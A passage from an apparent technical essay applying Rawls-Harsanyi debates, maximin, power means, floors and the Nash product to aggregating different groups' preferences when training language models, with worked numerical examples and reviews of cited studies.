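A chooser can also be cautious without following maximin. If she values each outcome at the square root of its number, then even with an 80% chance of being in group 1, A is worth 2.53 to her on average and C is worth 2.56, so she picks C. Harsanyi would reject this adjustment if the numbers were von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, because those already include her caution. They are built from a person's choices between gambles, so that she prefers one gamble to another exactly when its expected value is higher.

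Rawls thinks von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities are unsuitable for ethics because they reflect people's taste for gambling, which has no moral significance. Harsanyi replies that they show how much people care about things. On this view, a man who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000 attaches unusual importance to having $1,000. Neither argument carries over directly to reward scores. A Bradley-Terry model infers these scores from how consistently raters choose one response over another, so the scores need not reflect anyone's attitude to risk, and a chooser behind the veil would not necessarily maximise their average.

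Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that it is a mistake to treat the disagreement as a technical one about decision theory. In his account, Rawls leaves out probabilities to model autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi assigns equal chances to express an ideal of impersonality. The running example supports this reading, because the chooser's decision depends on what the veil hides, and a developer cannot use decision theory to decide what the veil should hide.

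### Harsanyi's counterexamples

Harsanyi attacks maximin both as a rule for risk and as a rule for distribution. Against the first, he imagines a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job in New York and an excellent job in Chicago that requires taking a plane, which might crash. Maximin compares only the worst outcomes, here a bad job and death, so it requires the New York job, however safe the plane and however good the Chicago job. By the same reasoning, nobody should ever cross a street. Harsanyi argues that maximin violates continuity, by which he means continuity in probabilities: a danger should matter less as its chance approaches zero. Maximin does satisfy continuity in utilities, which is a separate condition.

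This example is a reason not to derive the rule for distribution from the rule for risk. It doesn't refute the rule for distribution, because a small group of badly served people actually exists, while an unlikely crash probably won't happen.

Harsanyi's other cases concern distribution directly. In one, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live only a few months longer. Harsanyi says that the difference principle would give the drug to the cancer patient, who is less fortunate, but that common sense would give it to the other patient.

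But he identifies the less fortunate patient by their condition before treatment, whereas maximin in utilities compares outcomes after it. Whoever goes without the drug dies now, so the lowest utility may be about the same either way. Under leximin, the choice then depends on the survivor's utility, so the drug goes to the patient who would recover. The example works only if the cancer patient is worse off for some further reason, such as a harder life up to that point. A developer can make a similar mistake by giving priority to the group with the lowest reward under the reference policy, when a different group would have the lowest reward under the policy she is considering.

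Another of his cases avoids this problem. A society has surplus resources that it cannot divide. It can use them either to teach higher mathematics to a person with exceptional talent and a passion for the subject, or to give remedial training to a person with a severe intellectual disability, who might learn to tie his shoelaces and take some minor satisfaction in it. If the second person is worse off whatever the society does, maximin requires spending everything on the training.

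Rawls had written that counterexamples need care, because every theory is probably wrong somewhere and what matters is how often and how far. Harsanyi thought this could excuse errors in a theory's details but not in its central principle. In 1974 Rawls also answered that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle" and does not apply to how a doctor should treat patients. Harsanyi replied in a postscript that the examples can be made as large as one likes. A government, for example, has to decide whether scarce medical staff should first treat the patients who would benefit most or the most hopeless cases, and this affects hundreds of thousands of people. He asked at what number of people one set of moral principles would give way to another.

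Rawls limits his principle to the institutions that shape people's whole lives, so the number of people affected is not the only test of whether it applies. This makes his answer hard for a developer to use. A reply to one prompt is a very small-scale decision, and even a widely used model is not a society's constitution or economic system. Harsanyi accepts maximin as an approximation in work such as designing income taxes, because it requires less detailed comparison of people's utilities.

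### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi had another argument for adding up utilities, which does not need a veil. Sen sets out the theorem, which dates from 1955, and its three premises. Each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Society's preferences satisfy them too. And if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, society is also indifferent, a condition called Pareto indifference. It follows that society's utility *W* is a weighted sum of individual utilities. For any lottery *L*,

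$$W(L) = a_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i \, U_i(L)$$

where $U_i(L)$ is person *i*'s expected utility. Making the weights equal takes a further assumption of symmetry.

The axioms require a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries, continuity in probabilities, and independence. Independence means that replacing one part of a lottery with something equally good leaves the whole lottery equally good. For example, if *L* and *M* are equally good, then a coin toss between *L* and *N* is as good as a coin toss between *M* and *N*.

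The proof is short. By Pareto indifference, *W* can depend only on the list of expected utilities, so we can write it as $f(U_1, \dots, U_n)$. The axioms make *W* an expected value, just like each $U_i$, so when we mix two lotteries, all these values mix in the same proportions:

$$f\big(p\,u + (1-p)\,v\big) = p\,f(u) + (1-p)\,f(v)$$

Only a weighted sum plus a constant behaves in this way.

A response D that gives each group 5 for certain shows the conflict with maximin. A coin toss between A and B also gives each group an expected 5, so both groups are indifferent between D and the toss. Society must then be indifferent too, which puts *W*(D) halfway between *W*(A) and *W*(B). But maximin ranks D above both A and B, because the lowest utility is 5 under D and 0 under each of the others. Anyone who extends maximin to lotteries therefore has to give up one of the premises.

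*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) cites Harsanyi's theorem to justify training language models towards the population's average utility. The theorem supports that target less firmly than the citation suggests, because it concerns utilities derived from choices between gambles and doesn't specify how to weight them, whereas the paper uses Bradley-Terry utilities. The paper's method fits a reward model by how often its ranking agrees with the raters' choices. In simulations, the model's ranking disagreed with the population's average preferences on 8% of pairs, compared with 12% for the standard method.

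The method's guarantee assumes that people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, and a response that badly harms a minority can violate this assumption. In the earlier variant where A harms group 2, most marks still favour A, so the method would rank A first even though C has the higher average.

Sen thinks the theorem itself establishes very little. He imagines a judge who compares two social states. Two people have welfare levels of 5 and 2 in *x*, and 10 and 0 in *y*. The judge prefers *x*, although its welfare levels add up to 7 and those of *y* to 10. If her preferences satisfy the axioms, some set of numbers will represent them as a sum, for instance 7 and 4 for *x* and 10 and 0 for *y*, so that *x* has the larger total, 11 against 10. The theorem guarantees that such numbers exist, but they already reflect her concern for equality and need not measure how well off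 anybody is.

### Diamond's objection and two versions of maximin

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond questioned whether society's preferences should satisfy independence. Suppose the two groups are the same size and the model must give either A or B. Giving A for certain is then as good as giving B for certain, and independence implies that tossing a coin is no better than either. Yet the toss gives each group a chance of getting what it prefers, while giving A for certain leaves group 2 with none. Someone who prefers the toss cares about how society arrives at an outcome as well as what the outcome is.

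In another 1975 paper, Harsanyi answered that people who act for others must follow higher standards of rationality than they do in their own affairs. Sen finds that this answer takes little account of Diamond's concern. The two sides disagree about whether following independence is a higher standard of rationality when the decision affects several people.

A developer faces the same disagreement when she decides where to take the minimum. She can work out each group's expected utility and then take the lowest, or take the lowest utility in each outcome and then average over outcomes:

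$$\min_g \mathbb{E}[u_g] \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\min_g u_g\big]$$

The second number can never be larger than the first, and in the running example the two versions choose different policies.

| Policy | Group 1's expected utility | Group 2's expected utility | Minimum expectation | Expected minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C always | 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C with probability 5/6, B with 1/6 | 5.83 | 5.83 | 5.83 | 4.17 |
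| A or B, with probability 1/2 each | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The lottery between C and B has the highest minimum expectation, but its expected minimum is only 4.17, because the lowest utility is 5 when C is drawn, which happens five times in six, and 0 when B is drawn. Choosing C outright gives the highest expected minimum, 5. No lottery can do better, since an average of several minimums cannot exceed the highest of them.

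The minimum expectation satisfies Pareto indifference because it depends only on the groups' expected utilities. But it violates independence, since it assigns 0 to both A and B and 5 to a coin toss between them. This agrees with Diamond's view that the toss is better.

The expected minimum is an average over outcomes, so it satisfies independence, but it violates Pareto indifference. It gives D a value of 5 and the coin toss a value of 0, although both groups are indifferent between them. If D gave each group 4.9, both groups would prefer the toss, but the rule would still choose D. Harsanyi's theorem implies that no third version of maximin can avoid both problems.

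Which version suits a language model depends on how people experience its randomness. A model normally draws a new response for every conversation. If 6,000 members of group 1 each ask the question once, about 5,000 get C and 1,000 get B, which is worth nothing to them. The group's average of 5.83 doesn't describe what those 1,000 people received. But if each person asks many questions of modest importance, her good and bad draws largely even out, and the expectation describes what she gets. The expected minimum is the safer measure when a lot depends on a single answer, or when everybody receives the same one, as with a published summary.

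### Losing on a whole class of prompts

The max-min policy maximises the lowest expected reward, so it uses the first version. In training, the average runs over prompts as well as responses:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_g \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_g(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

A group can therefore do very badly on one kind of prompt and make up for it on others. Suppose we compare two policies, ignoring the KL penalty, on prompts that are 80% everyday requests and 20% about religion.

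| Policy | Group | Everyday prompts | Religious prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 6 | 7 | 6.2 |
| First | 2 | 8 | 0 | 6.4 |
| Second | 1 | 6 | 5 | 5.8 |
| Second | 2 | 8 | 5 | 7.4 |

Under the first policy, group 2 gets nothing from any answer about religion, yet group 1 counts as the worst-off because its average is slightly lower. The objective scores this policy higher, at 6.2 against 5.8. If the developer took the minimum separately for each kind of prompt and then averaged the results, the first policy would score 4.8 and the second 5.8, so she would choose the second.

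The result also depends on which prompts she collects. If 30% of them were about religion, group 2's average under the first policy would fall to 5.6, and the second policy would win with a lowest group average of 5.7, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

Averaging across prompts is easier to defend when the same people ask both everyday and religious questions, because those who get bad answers about religion also get good everyday ones. This defence fails if the members of group 2 who ask about religion rarely use the model for anything else. A developer can address this by treating "group 2 on religious prompts" as a separate group when taking the minimum, but it then gets the same absolute priority as any other group when it is the worst off.

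### What people choose behind a veil

Rawls's account predicts that people who don't know their position will choose to help the worst-off, while Harsanyi's predicts that they will choose to maximise the total or average. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested these predictions in five online studies with 2,508 participants in the United Kingdom. The analysis included the 2,101 who answered both comprehension questions correctly.

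Each participant joined a group of four who harvested trees from fields of different densities. In most of the studies, participants believed the other three were people, but they were computer bots. Each participant chose whether an AI assistant would help the most disadvantaged members harvest trees or collect as many trees as possible by helping those with the densest fields. Participants behind the veil chose before they learned which field was theirs, and the control group chose afterwards. The table gives the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged behind the veil, relative to the control group.

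| Study | Participants | Design | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Written task | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat of study 1 | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | 235 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | No significant effect |

For example, an odds ratio of 2.6 would raise a share of 50% to 72%. The larger studies give more reliable estimates of the effect's size, and these are well below the first estimate. Study 5 suggests that the effect may depend on describing the principles in words, though a study of that size could also miss a moderate effect.

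Weidinger and colleagues then gave participants a new field at random and asked them to choose again. Among those in study 2 who had first chosen to help the disadvantaged but would now gain from switching, 66% of the veil group kept to their choice, compared with 30% of the control group. Among those who had first chosen the largest harvest and would now gain from switching, only 29% of the veil group kept to their choice, about the same as in the control group (33%). The veil group's persistence in helping the disadvantaged fits Rawls's expectation that people would still endorse a choice made behind the veil after learning their position.

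The studies are less informative about why people chose as they did. In study 1, mentions of fairness accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, and attitudes to risk for 6.5%. But the mentions came from explanations participants wrote after choosing, and someone who has just helped the disadvantaged is likely to call it fair. In study 4 the veil had an effect even though participants knew no other person could benefit, so concern for others can't be the whole explanation. But in an experiment by the economist Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch, which Weidinger and colleagues cite, people behind a veil gave the worst-off more priority when the decision affected others than when it affected only themselves, which suggests that more than risk is involved.

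Reasoning behind a veil of ignorance doesn't always lead people to prioritise the worst-off. A 2019 paper by Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman, which Weidinger and colleagues also cite, is titled *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*.

The five studies also offered only two principles. In laboratory experiments on Rawls's theory in the 1980s, the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer found support for hybrids, which guarantee everyone a minimum and then maximise the average. In the running example, a developer could set a floor of 3 for each group's expected utility. The best policy would then give C 60% of the time and A 40%. Group 1 would get 8.2 and group 2 would get 3, for an average of 7.16 per person, which is higher than C's 6.6 but below A's 8. Someone who prefers this policy to C cares about the worst-off without giving them absolute priority.

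## Small gains for the worst-off against large losses for many

Suppose one person in a society of a thousand has a utility of 1 and the other 999 have 10 each. A reform would raise the worst-off person to 1.01 and lower everyone else to 5. Maximin and leximin both count this as an improvement. The main objection to the egalitarian rule is that it accepts such large losses for so many people in return for such a small gain to one. Harsanyi's example of the gifted mathematician is a version of this objection.

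Preference training can produce the same kind of trade. Add a third group to the running example, with utilities of −1 for A, −0.99 for B and −1 for C. Maximin then depends on this group alone and selects B with probability 1. Group 1 gets 0 instead of the 7 it would get from C, while the third group gains 0.01, which is probably less than the error in any reward model. With a KL penalty at β = 1, a gain of 0.01 instead justifies almost no movement away from the reference policy, so the trained model stays close to it and the other two groups miss the improvements that training could have brought them.

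### Two failures that are hard to avoid together

In *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices*, Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010) show how hard it is for a rule to reject both these trades and their opposite, in which tiny gains for enough well-off people justify ruining somebody. Sakamoto (2025) restates their conditions and gives short proofs in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*.

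Minimal non-aggregation requires that some substantial gain for a person at the bottom, below a poverty line, be worth some small loss to each of any number of people who remain above a higher line. Minimal aggregation requires that, for at least one population size, a small enough loss to one person be acceptable if everyone else gains enough. Replication invariance requires that the ranking of two options stay the same if we replace the population with several copies of itself. No transitive ranking, even one that leaves some pairs of options unranked, satisfies these three conditions along with weak Pareto and the Pigou-Dalton principle.

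A numerical example shows how the conflict arises. Suppose that raising one person at the bottom by 1 justifies a loss of 0.01 to each person above 8, however many there are. Suppose also that in a population with one person at 1 and nine at 10, we may lower the one to 0.9 if the nine rise to 11. If we make 2,000 copies of this population, replication invariance implies that the same trade is still acceptable. It leaves 2,000 people at 0.9 and 18,000 at 11.

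Non-aggregation then allows raising one of the 2,000 by 1 while taking 0.01 from each of the 18,000. Pigou-Dalton allows sharing that gain equally among the 2,000, so each of them is up by 0.0005. After 101 rounds of these two steps, the 2,000 are at 0.9505 and the 18,000 are at 9.99. Every step was acceptable, but weak Pareto rules out the result because everyone is worse off than at the start, when the 2,000 were at 1 and the 18,000 were at 10.

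The same rounds explain why someone who gives up aggregation ends up with maximin. They took the bottom group from 0.9 to 0.9505 and the top group from 11 to 9.99. In the original population of ten, a gain of about 0.05 for one person therefore outweighs a loss of 1.01 for each of the other nine. We had assumed only that a gain of 1 outweighs losses of 0.01. With more copies, the gain can be as small as we like. Fleurbaey and Tungodden prove that non-aggregation, replication invariance and the two background conditions together require society to follow maximin whenever the lowest utilities differ.

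A developer who describes her raters by their shares has already accepted replication invariance, the obvious condition to drop, because shares of 80% and 20% stay the same when the population doubles. In Sakamoto's explanation of the difficulty, a rule that satisfies the condition gives each person in a population of *n* a weight proportional to 1/*n*, which shrinks towards zero as the population grows. Only absolute priority can then protect one person against everybody else.

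Dropping replication invariance is also not enough if aggregation depends on the number of people who gain. Suppose that a fixed number of people, each gaining enough, always outweighs one person's small loss. Sakamoto shows that this contradicts non-aggregation and weak Pareto, even without replication invariance or Pigou-Dalton. Non-aggregation favours raising poor people one at a time, with a small loss to every rich person each time. Aggregation then allows the poor's gains to be reversed in steps, each of which benefits a different group of rich people. In a large enough population, the poor lose more than they gained, and each rich person gains only once after losing many times, so everyone ends up worse off, contrary to weak Pareto. If aggregation instead requires a fixed share of the population to gain, it is compatible with non-aggregation once replication invariance is dropped.

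These theorems matter less to a developer who lists two or five groups and gives each one entry, because she never has to weigh one entry against an unlimited number of others. She still faces a tradeoff within each group, where averaging lets small gains for many members outweigh one member's ruin.

### Replies to the objection

Rawls replied that the principle applies to basic institutions and not to small decisions. This reply is somewhat more convincing because institutions such as tax systems can be adjusted in many ways. If 999 people stand to keep 5 each, taxing a small part of that would give the worst-off person far more than 0.01, so a society would rarely have to choose between 0.01 for that person and 5 for each of the others.

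A language model can partly substitute lotteries over responses for taxes. Suppose only two responses are available, and they give the two groups utilities of (10, 1) and (5, 1.01). Maximin picks the second, which halves group 1's utility. If response B, with utilities (0, 10), is also available, the model can give B 47% of the time and the (10, 1) response otherwise, so that each group expects about 5.26. The lottery avoids the extreme trade because the worst-off group likes one of the responses. The third group in the earlier example likes none of the available responses, so no lottery can help it much. Restricting maximin to institutions would mean not applying it to the model at all.

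Another reply is that claims do not add up across people. Sakamoto quotes a case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in which electrical equipment has fallen on a man, Jones, in a television station's transmitter room. He is receiving extremely painful shocks, and rescuing him means interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks that we should rescue him at once, however many people are watching. Each viewer's complaint is trivial next to Jones's, and on this view a million trivial complaints do not combine into a serious one. Sharing the cost of a very expensive drug for a few patients with an intractable disease has the same structure, because everyone else loses only a little.

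This argument supports the worst-off when each of the others loses little, as with Jones, who has far more at stake than any viewer. The main objection to maximin is about a case where each of the others loses a lot. There, the person who would gain 0.01 has far less at stake than any of the 999 who would lose 5, so comparing people one at a time counts against maximin unless being worse off makes a claim 500 times as strong.

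In the running example, one-at-a-time comparison favours C over A, because a member of group 2 has 5 at stake and a member of group 1 has only 3. It also favours C over the max-min lottery, which, compared with C, would lower a group 1 member's expected utility by 1.17 and raise a group 2 member's by only 0.83. With two groups, favouring the person with more at stake gives the same result as adding the groups' utilities with equal weights. With more people and options, the method can become intransitive, as Sakamoto notes of some proposals in this tradition. That is awkward for training, because any objective that gives each policy a single number produces a transitive ranking.

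The remaining reply is to accept the objection but keep the rule's concern for the worst off. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, explore theories that give the worse off some priority without making it absolute. Under such a theory, a small gain for a badly off person outweighs a somewhat larger loss to someone better off, but not an enormous one. The developer has to decide how much priority to give the worse off, and in what form.

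### Power means and the Nash product

In the running example, every policy worth considering lies on a path from A to C and then to the max-min lottery. Moving from A to C gives group 2 much more for each point lost from the average than moving from C to the lottery does. The weaker rules differ in how far along this path they go.

A power mean has one adjustable exponent, ρ, which is at most 1. If $U_g$ is group *g*'s expected utility and $s_g$ its share of the population, then

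$$M_\rho = \Big(\sum_g s_g \, U_g^{\,\rho}\Big)^{1/\rho}$$

At ρ = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as ρ goes to minus infinity it approaches the lowest utility. A small gain for group *g* counts in proportion to $s_g U_g^{\rho-1}$. If one person has half as much utility as another, a small gain for the first counts twice as much as the same gain for the second at ρ = 0, four times as much at ρ = −1 and 64 times as much at ρ = −5.

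| Exponent ρ | Best policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A always | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 31% C, 69% A | 9.06 | 1.57 | 7.56 |
| 0 | 67% C, 33% A | 8 | 3.33 | 7.07 |
| −1 | 93% C, 7% A | 7.21 | 4.65 | 6.70 |
| −1.6 to −4.1 | C always | 7 | 5 | 6.6 |
| −10 | 91% C, 9% B | 6.37 | 5.45 | 6.19 |
| Minus infinity | 83% C, 17% B | 5.83 | 5.83 | 5.83 |

Group 2 gets most of its gain by the time the exponent falls to −1, which gives it 4.65. Lowering the exponent further adds less than 1.2 in total and reduces the average by 0.87.

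The formula divides by zero at ρ = 0, but its limit there is the Nash product, in which each group's share is its exponent:

$$\prod_g U_g^{\,s_g}$$

Many writers give the groups equal exponents and multiply their utilities. A and B then score 0, C scores 35, and no lottery does better than C. With exponents equal to the shares, as in the table, the best policy gives C only two-thirds of the time. Doubling all of one group's utilities doesn't change which policy the Nash product selects, because it multiplies every policy's score by the same factor. But the Nash product needs non-negative utilities, as do power means in general, and reward models often produce negative scores.

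### Rank weights, floors and mixtures

A generalised Gini sum sorts people from worst off to best off and gives the lower positions more weight:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} a_k \, u_{[k]}, \qquad a_1 \ge a_2 \ge \dots \ge a_n \ge 0$$

where $u_{[k]}$ is the *k*-th lowest utility. For five people, the weights behind the ordinary Gini index are 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1, each divided by 25. The sum then equals the average multiplied by one minus the Gini index. With four members of group 1 and one of group 2, A scores 6.4 and C scores 6.28, so this standard measure of inequality isn't enough to change the utilitarian choice. C wins once the worst-off fifth of the population has more than 37.5% of the weight, and the max-min lottery wins above 58.3%.

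Steeply falling weights bring back the original objection in a large population. Fleurbaey and Tungodden proposed a version in which each weight is a fixed fraction of the one before, as a compromise for a population of fixed size. Sakamoto tests a generalisation that divides each weight by 1.01 to get the next and applies the weights to the square roots of utilities. In one option, a million people have 100 each. In the other, one person has 90, 999 people have 100 each, and the remaining 999,000 have 300 each. The rule prefers the first option, avoiding a loss of 10 for one person but forgoing gains of 200 each for 999,000 others, because the weights beyond the thousandth person are nearly zero.

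The hybrid rules from Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments set a floor *f*:

$$\max_\pi \sum_g s_g U_g \quad \text{subject to} \quad U_g \ge f \ \text{ for every } g$$

With a floor of 4, the best policy gives C 80% of the time and A 20%. Group 1 gets 7.6, group 2 gets 4 and the average is 6.88. Each extra unit of floor lowers the average by 0.28 until the floor reaches 5. Above that, the model has to mix in B, and each extra unit lowers the average by 0.92. No policy can meet a floor above the max-min value, 5.83, so a developer needs to know that value before promising a floor.

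She could try to reach the floor by adjusting the groups' weights in an ordinary average. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for dividing a labelling budget among groups. If some allocation meets all the floors, there are weights for which at least one of the best allocations meets them, though others may not. In the running example, the required weights are 62.5% for group 1 and 37.5% for group 2, which make A, C and every mixture of the two tie at 6.25. The tied policies include the one that gives group 2 its 4, but also A, which gives it nothing.

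The simplest compromise puts a weight χ, between 0 and 1, on the minimum and the rest on the average:

$$(1-\chi)\sum_g s_g U_g + \chi \min_g U_g$$

Group Robust Preference Optimization, which trains on the worst-group loss, has a trade-off term of this sort. In the running example, the best policy is A for χ below 0.22, C from there to 0.48, and the max-min lottery above that. Group 2's expected utility therefore jumps from 0 to 5 at the first threshold, and between thresholds χ has no effect. The jumps occur because both parts of the objective change linearly along each segment of the path, so the best point is always at an end of a segment. A KL penalty smooths the jumps, but with a small β, a slight change in χ can still change the model a lot. No value of χ reliably gives group 2 an expected utility of 4, so a developer who wants that would do better to set the floor directly.

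Sakamoto replaces the minimum with the total shortfall below a threshold θ:

$$\lambda_n \sum_{i:\,u_i<\theta} (u_i - \theta) + (1-\lambda_n)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i$$

With five people and θ = 4, applying the rule to expected utilities makes A the best policy when λ is below 0.22. Above 0.22, the best policy is 80% C and 20% A, however large λ becomes, because priority for the worst-off stops at the threshold θ. The formula sums the shortfalls but averages the utilities, and the weight $\lambda_n$ depends on population size. The rule therefore gives up replication invariance and satisfies both non-aggregation and the share-based version of aggregation.

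However, it still allows large gains to others to outweigh one person's loss. Sakamoto notes that with θ = 0 and λ = 0.2, a huge population with one person at −100 and the rest at 200 ranks above one with that person at 0 and the rest at 100. A cap on how much high utilities can count would prevent this, but it would also make further gains for the well-off nearly worthless.

### What changing the rule has done in practice

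Researchers have applied these rules to language models. Bakker and colleagues (2022) compared welfare functions for ranking candidate consensus statements. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) uses the power mean in training. Most of the paper assigns utilities to objectives, such as harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, rather than to groups of people, but it also allows several groups of users, each with its own weights and exponent for combining the objectives.

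The method starts from a target *c* for the power mean. In each round, it trains on a weighted average of the rewards, finds the point nearest to the resulting expected rewards that meets the target, and uses the direction toward that point to set the next round's weights. Existing methods can solve each round because it is an ordinary weighted-average problem.

When the exponent is minus infinity, the target is for every objective to reach *c*, and Xiong and Singh recover the max-min objective of *MaxMin-RLHF*. If *c* differs from the best achievable minimum by some amount, the policy's minimum falls short of that best minimum by at most (√*m* + 1) times that amount, where *m* is the number of objectives. If the two groups in the running example are the objectives and the KL penalty is ignored, a target of 6 is slightly too high for any policy to achieve. The closest policy gives the groups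 5.86 and 5.81, near the max-min value of 5.83.

They tested the method on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and measured success with ready-made reward models. They describe its results as better than those of max-min training, but their figures are mixed. For harmlessness and humour, the lower of the two scores was 1.10 with their method and 1.15 with max-min training. For harmlessness and helpfulness, it was 0.03 with their method and −0.14 with max-min training.

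At an exponent of 0.5, their policies usually ended closer to the target than policies trained on a plain weighted average, in one case by almost a full point of reward. The comparison favours their method because only their policies were trained to reach that target. It doesn't measure how much each objective would gain or lose if a developer changed only the exponent.

Ding and colleagues come closer to answering that question, although they use the power family to choose whose feedback to collect, not as the training objective. Their personas are simulated people described by user profiles. An AI model predicts each persona's preferences, and a limited budget covers collecting the true answers to 20% of the comparisons. A persona's utility measures how accurately the resulting labels represent its preferences, with 100% being perfect.

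Lowering the exponent from 1 to −5 raised the average utility of the worst-represented tenth by only 0.08 to 0.29 percentage points. After training on the labels, results for the personas in the training data differed by at most 0.13 points across four settings of the exponent and the extra weight for a chosen group. Picking informative comparisons instead of random ones made a larger difference, a gain of at least 0.37 points.

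The exponent had more effect when the budget also favoured a chosen group by doubling its members' weights. Lowering the exponent from 1 to −5 then stopped the budget from going to people whom the labels already represented well. This raised the worst tenth by 1.16 to 1.54 points and the overall average by 0.41 to 0.62 points, but left the chosen group worse off.

The effects were small because the worst-off personas did almost as well as the average one. In one collection, the average persona ended at about 90% and the worst tenth at about 88%. Ding and colleagues add 0.5 to each utility before applying the exponent, so even with an exponent of −5, a persona in the worst tenth had only about 13% more weight than an average one. In the running example, the same change of exponent raises group 2 from 0 to 5.12, because A gives one group everything and the other nothing. A developer can therefore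 expect the choice of rule to matter most on prompts where the groups want very different responses, and a test that averages over many uncontroversial prompts may hide the effect.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves a result that counts against every rule here except the weighted average. Different sets of group rewards can fit the same comparisons. Under weak technical assumptions, only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, plus a constant, ranks the responses the same way for every such set. Maximin and the Nash product can therefore rank the responses differently depending on which set is used.

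Adding 10 to all of group 2's utilities switched maximin's choice from C to A. The same change moves the share-weighted Nash policy from choosing C two-thirds of the time to always choosing A, and A then meets the floor of 4 without being mixed with C. A developer therefore has to decide where each group's zero lies before she can use an exponent or a floor, because it can't be determined from the comparisons alone.

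## Putting the groups' utilities on one scale

To apply maximin, a developer must know which group is worse off. Raters' marks don't contain that information, because each mark only compares two responses for one rater. Group 2's marks can show how much better B is than C for its own members, but not whether C leaves them better or worse off than group 1. The developer has to supply that comparison herself, and it determines the result in the running example.

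### The constant that comparisons leave free

Take group *g*'s reward and add a number $c_g(x)$ that can depend on the group and the prompt but not on the response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the new reward $r'_g = r_g + c_g$ predicts the same choices:

$$\sigma\big(r'_g(x,y) - r'_g(x,y')\big) = \sigma\big(r_g(x,y) + c_g(x) - r_g(x,y') - c_g(x)\big)$$
$$= \sigma\big(r_g(x,y) - r_g(x,y')\big)$$

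More data would not help, because both versions fit any set of marks equally well. A different noise model of the same kind would not help either, because the constant also cancels in the general form, which Halpern and colleagues write as $P(y \succ y') = F(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))$ for an increasing function *F*.

With a single reward model the constant is harmless, because it raises the expected reward of every policy by the same amount. With several groups, the lowest expected reward becomes

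$$\min_g \Big( \mathbb{E}\big[r_g(x,y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[c_g(x)\big] \Big)$$

The constants still don't affect which policies each group prefers. They do affect which group counts as the worst-off.

Suppose the fitted utilities for group 2 are all 6 too low, so that A, B and C score −6, 4 and −1. If the model gives C with probability *p* and B otherwise, group 1 expects 7*p* and group 2 appears to expect 4 − 5*p*. These are equal at *p* = 1/3. The developer sees 2.33 for each group and concludes that she has treated them equally, but group 2's true expected utility is 8.33.

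Other constants give other policies. If she adds 2 to group 2's true utilities, maximin chooses C every time. If she adds 10, it chooses A, and if she subtracts 10, it chooses B. Constants between −10 and 10 produce every mixture of B with C and of C with A. These are all the policies she cannot improve for one group without harming the other.

If we ignore the KL penalty, subtracting a suitable constant from each group's rewards can make maximin select any policy that no other policy beats for every group at once. The constant for each group is the reward it expects under that policy. Every group then expects exactly 0 from the policy, and no other policy gives every group more than 0, so maximin selects it. Until the developer fixes the constants, the rule excludes only policies that some other policy beats for every group.

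The constant can also differ between prompts. Raters never compare an answer about religion with one about cooking, so we can't tell from their marks on which of the two topics a group is badly served. When the objective averages over prompts, only each group's average constant matters. If the developer takes the minimum separately for each kind of prompt, she needs a defensible constant for each kind.

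### Why noisy raters get a compressed scale

The unit of measurement is uncertain as well. Suppose group *g* chooses according to

$$P_g(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(\kappa_g\,[u_g(y) - u_g(y')]\big)$$

where $\kappa_g$ is larger when the group's raters choose more consistently. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to their marks recovers $\kappa_g u_g$ plus a constant. It can't separate raters who care a lot but mark carelessly from raters who care little but mark carefully.

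If group 2's raters are twice as consistent as group 1's, the fitted rewards for group 2 are 0, 20 and 10. Group 1 then appears worse off under C, with 7 against group 2's 10, and the best lottery gives C 10/13 of the time and A 3/13. Group 2's true expected utility falls to 3.85. If its raters are half as consistent as group 1's, its fitted rewards are 0, 5 and 2.5, the lottery shifts towards B, and group 2's true expected utility is 7.37. So with these zeros, group 2 gets almost 50% less utility when its raters are twice as consistent as group 1's than when they are half as consistent.

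Careless rating can also distort the scale unevenly. Suppose raters mark a quarter of the pairs at random. With a true utility difference of 3, they would choose the better response 84% of the time instead of 95%, so the difference would appear to be 1.65. A true difference of 7 would appear to be 1.94, so multiplying the utilities by a single factor cannot correct both.

Disagreement inside a group has a similar effect. Aouad and colleagues analyse fitting one model to people with different preferences, assuming linear utilities and normally distributed differences between responses. The fitted reward is proportional to an average of people's utilities, weighted by the average variance of each person's choices. Someone who picks the same response 99% of the time has a variance of about 0.01 on that pair, compared with 0.25 for someone who picks at random.

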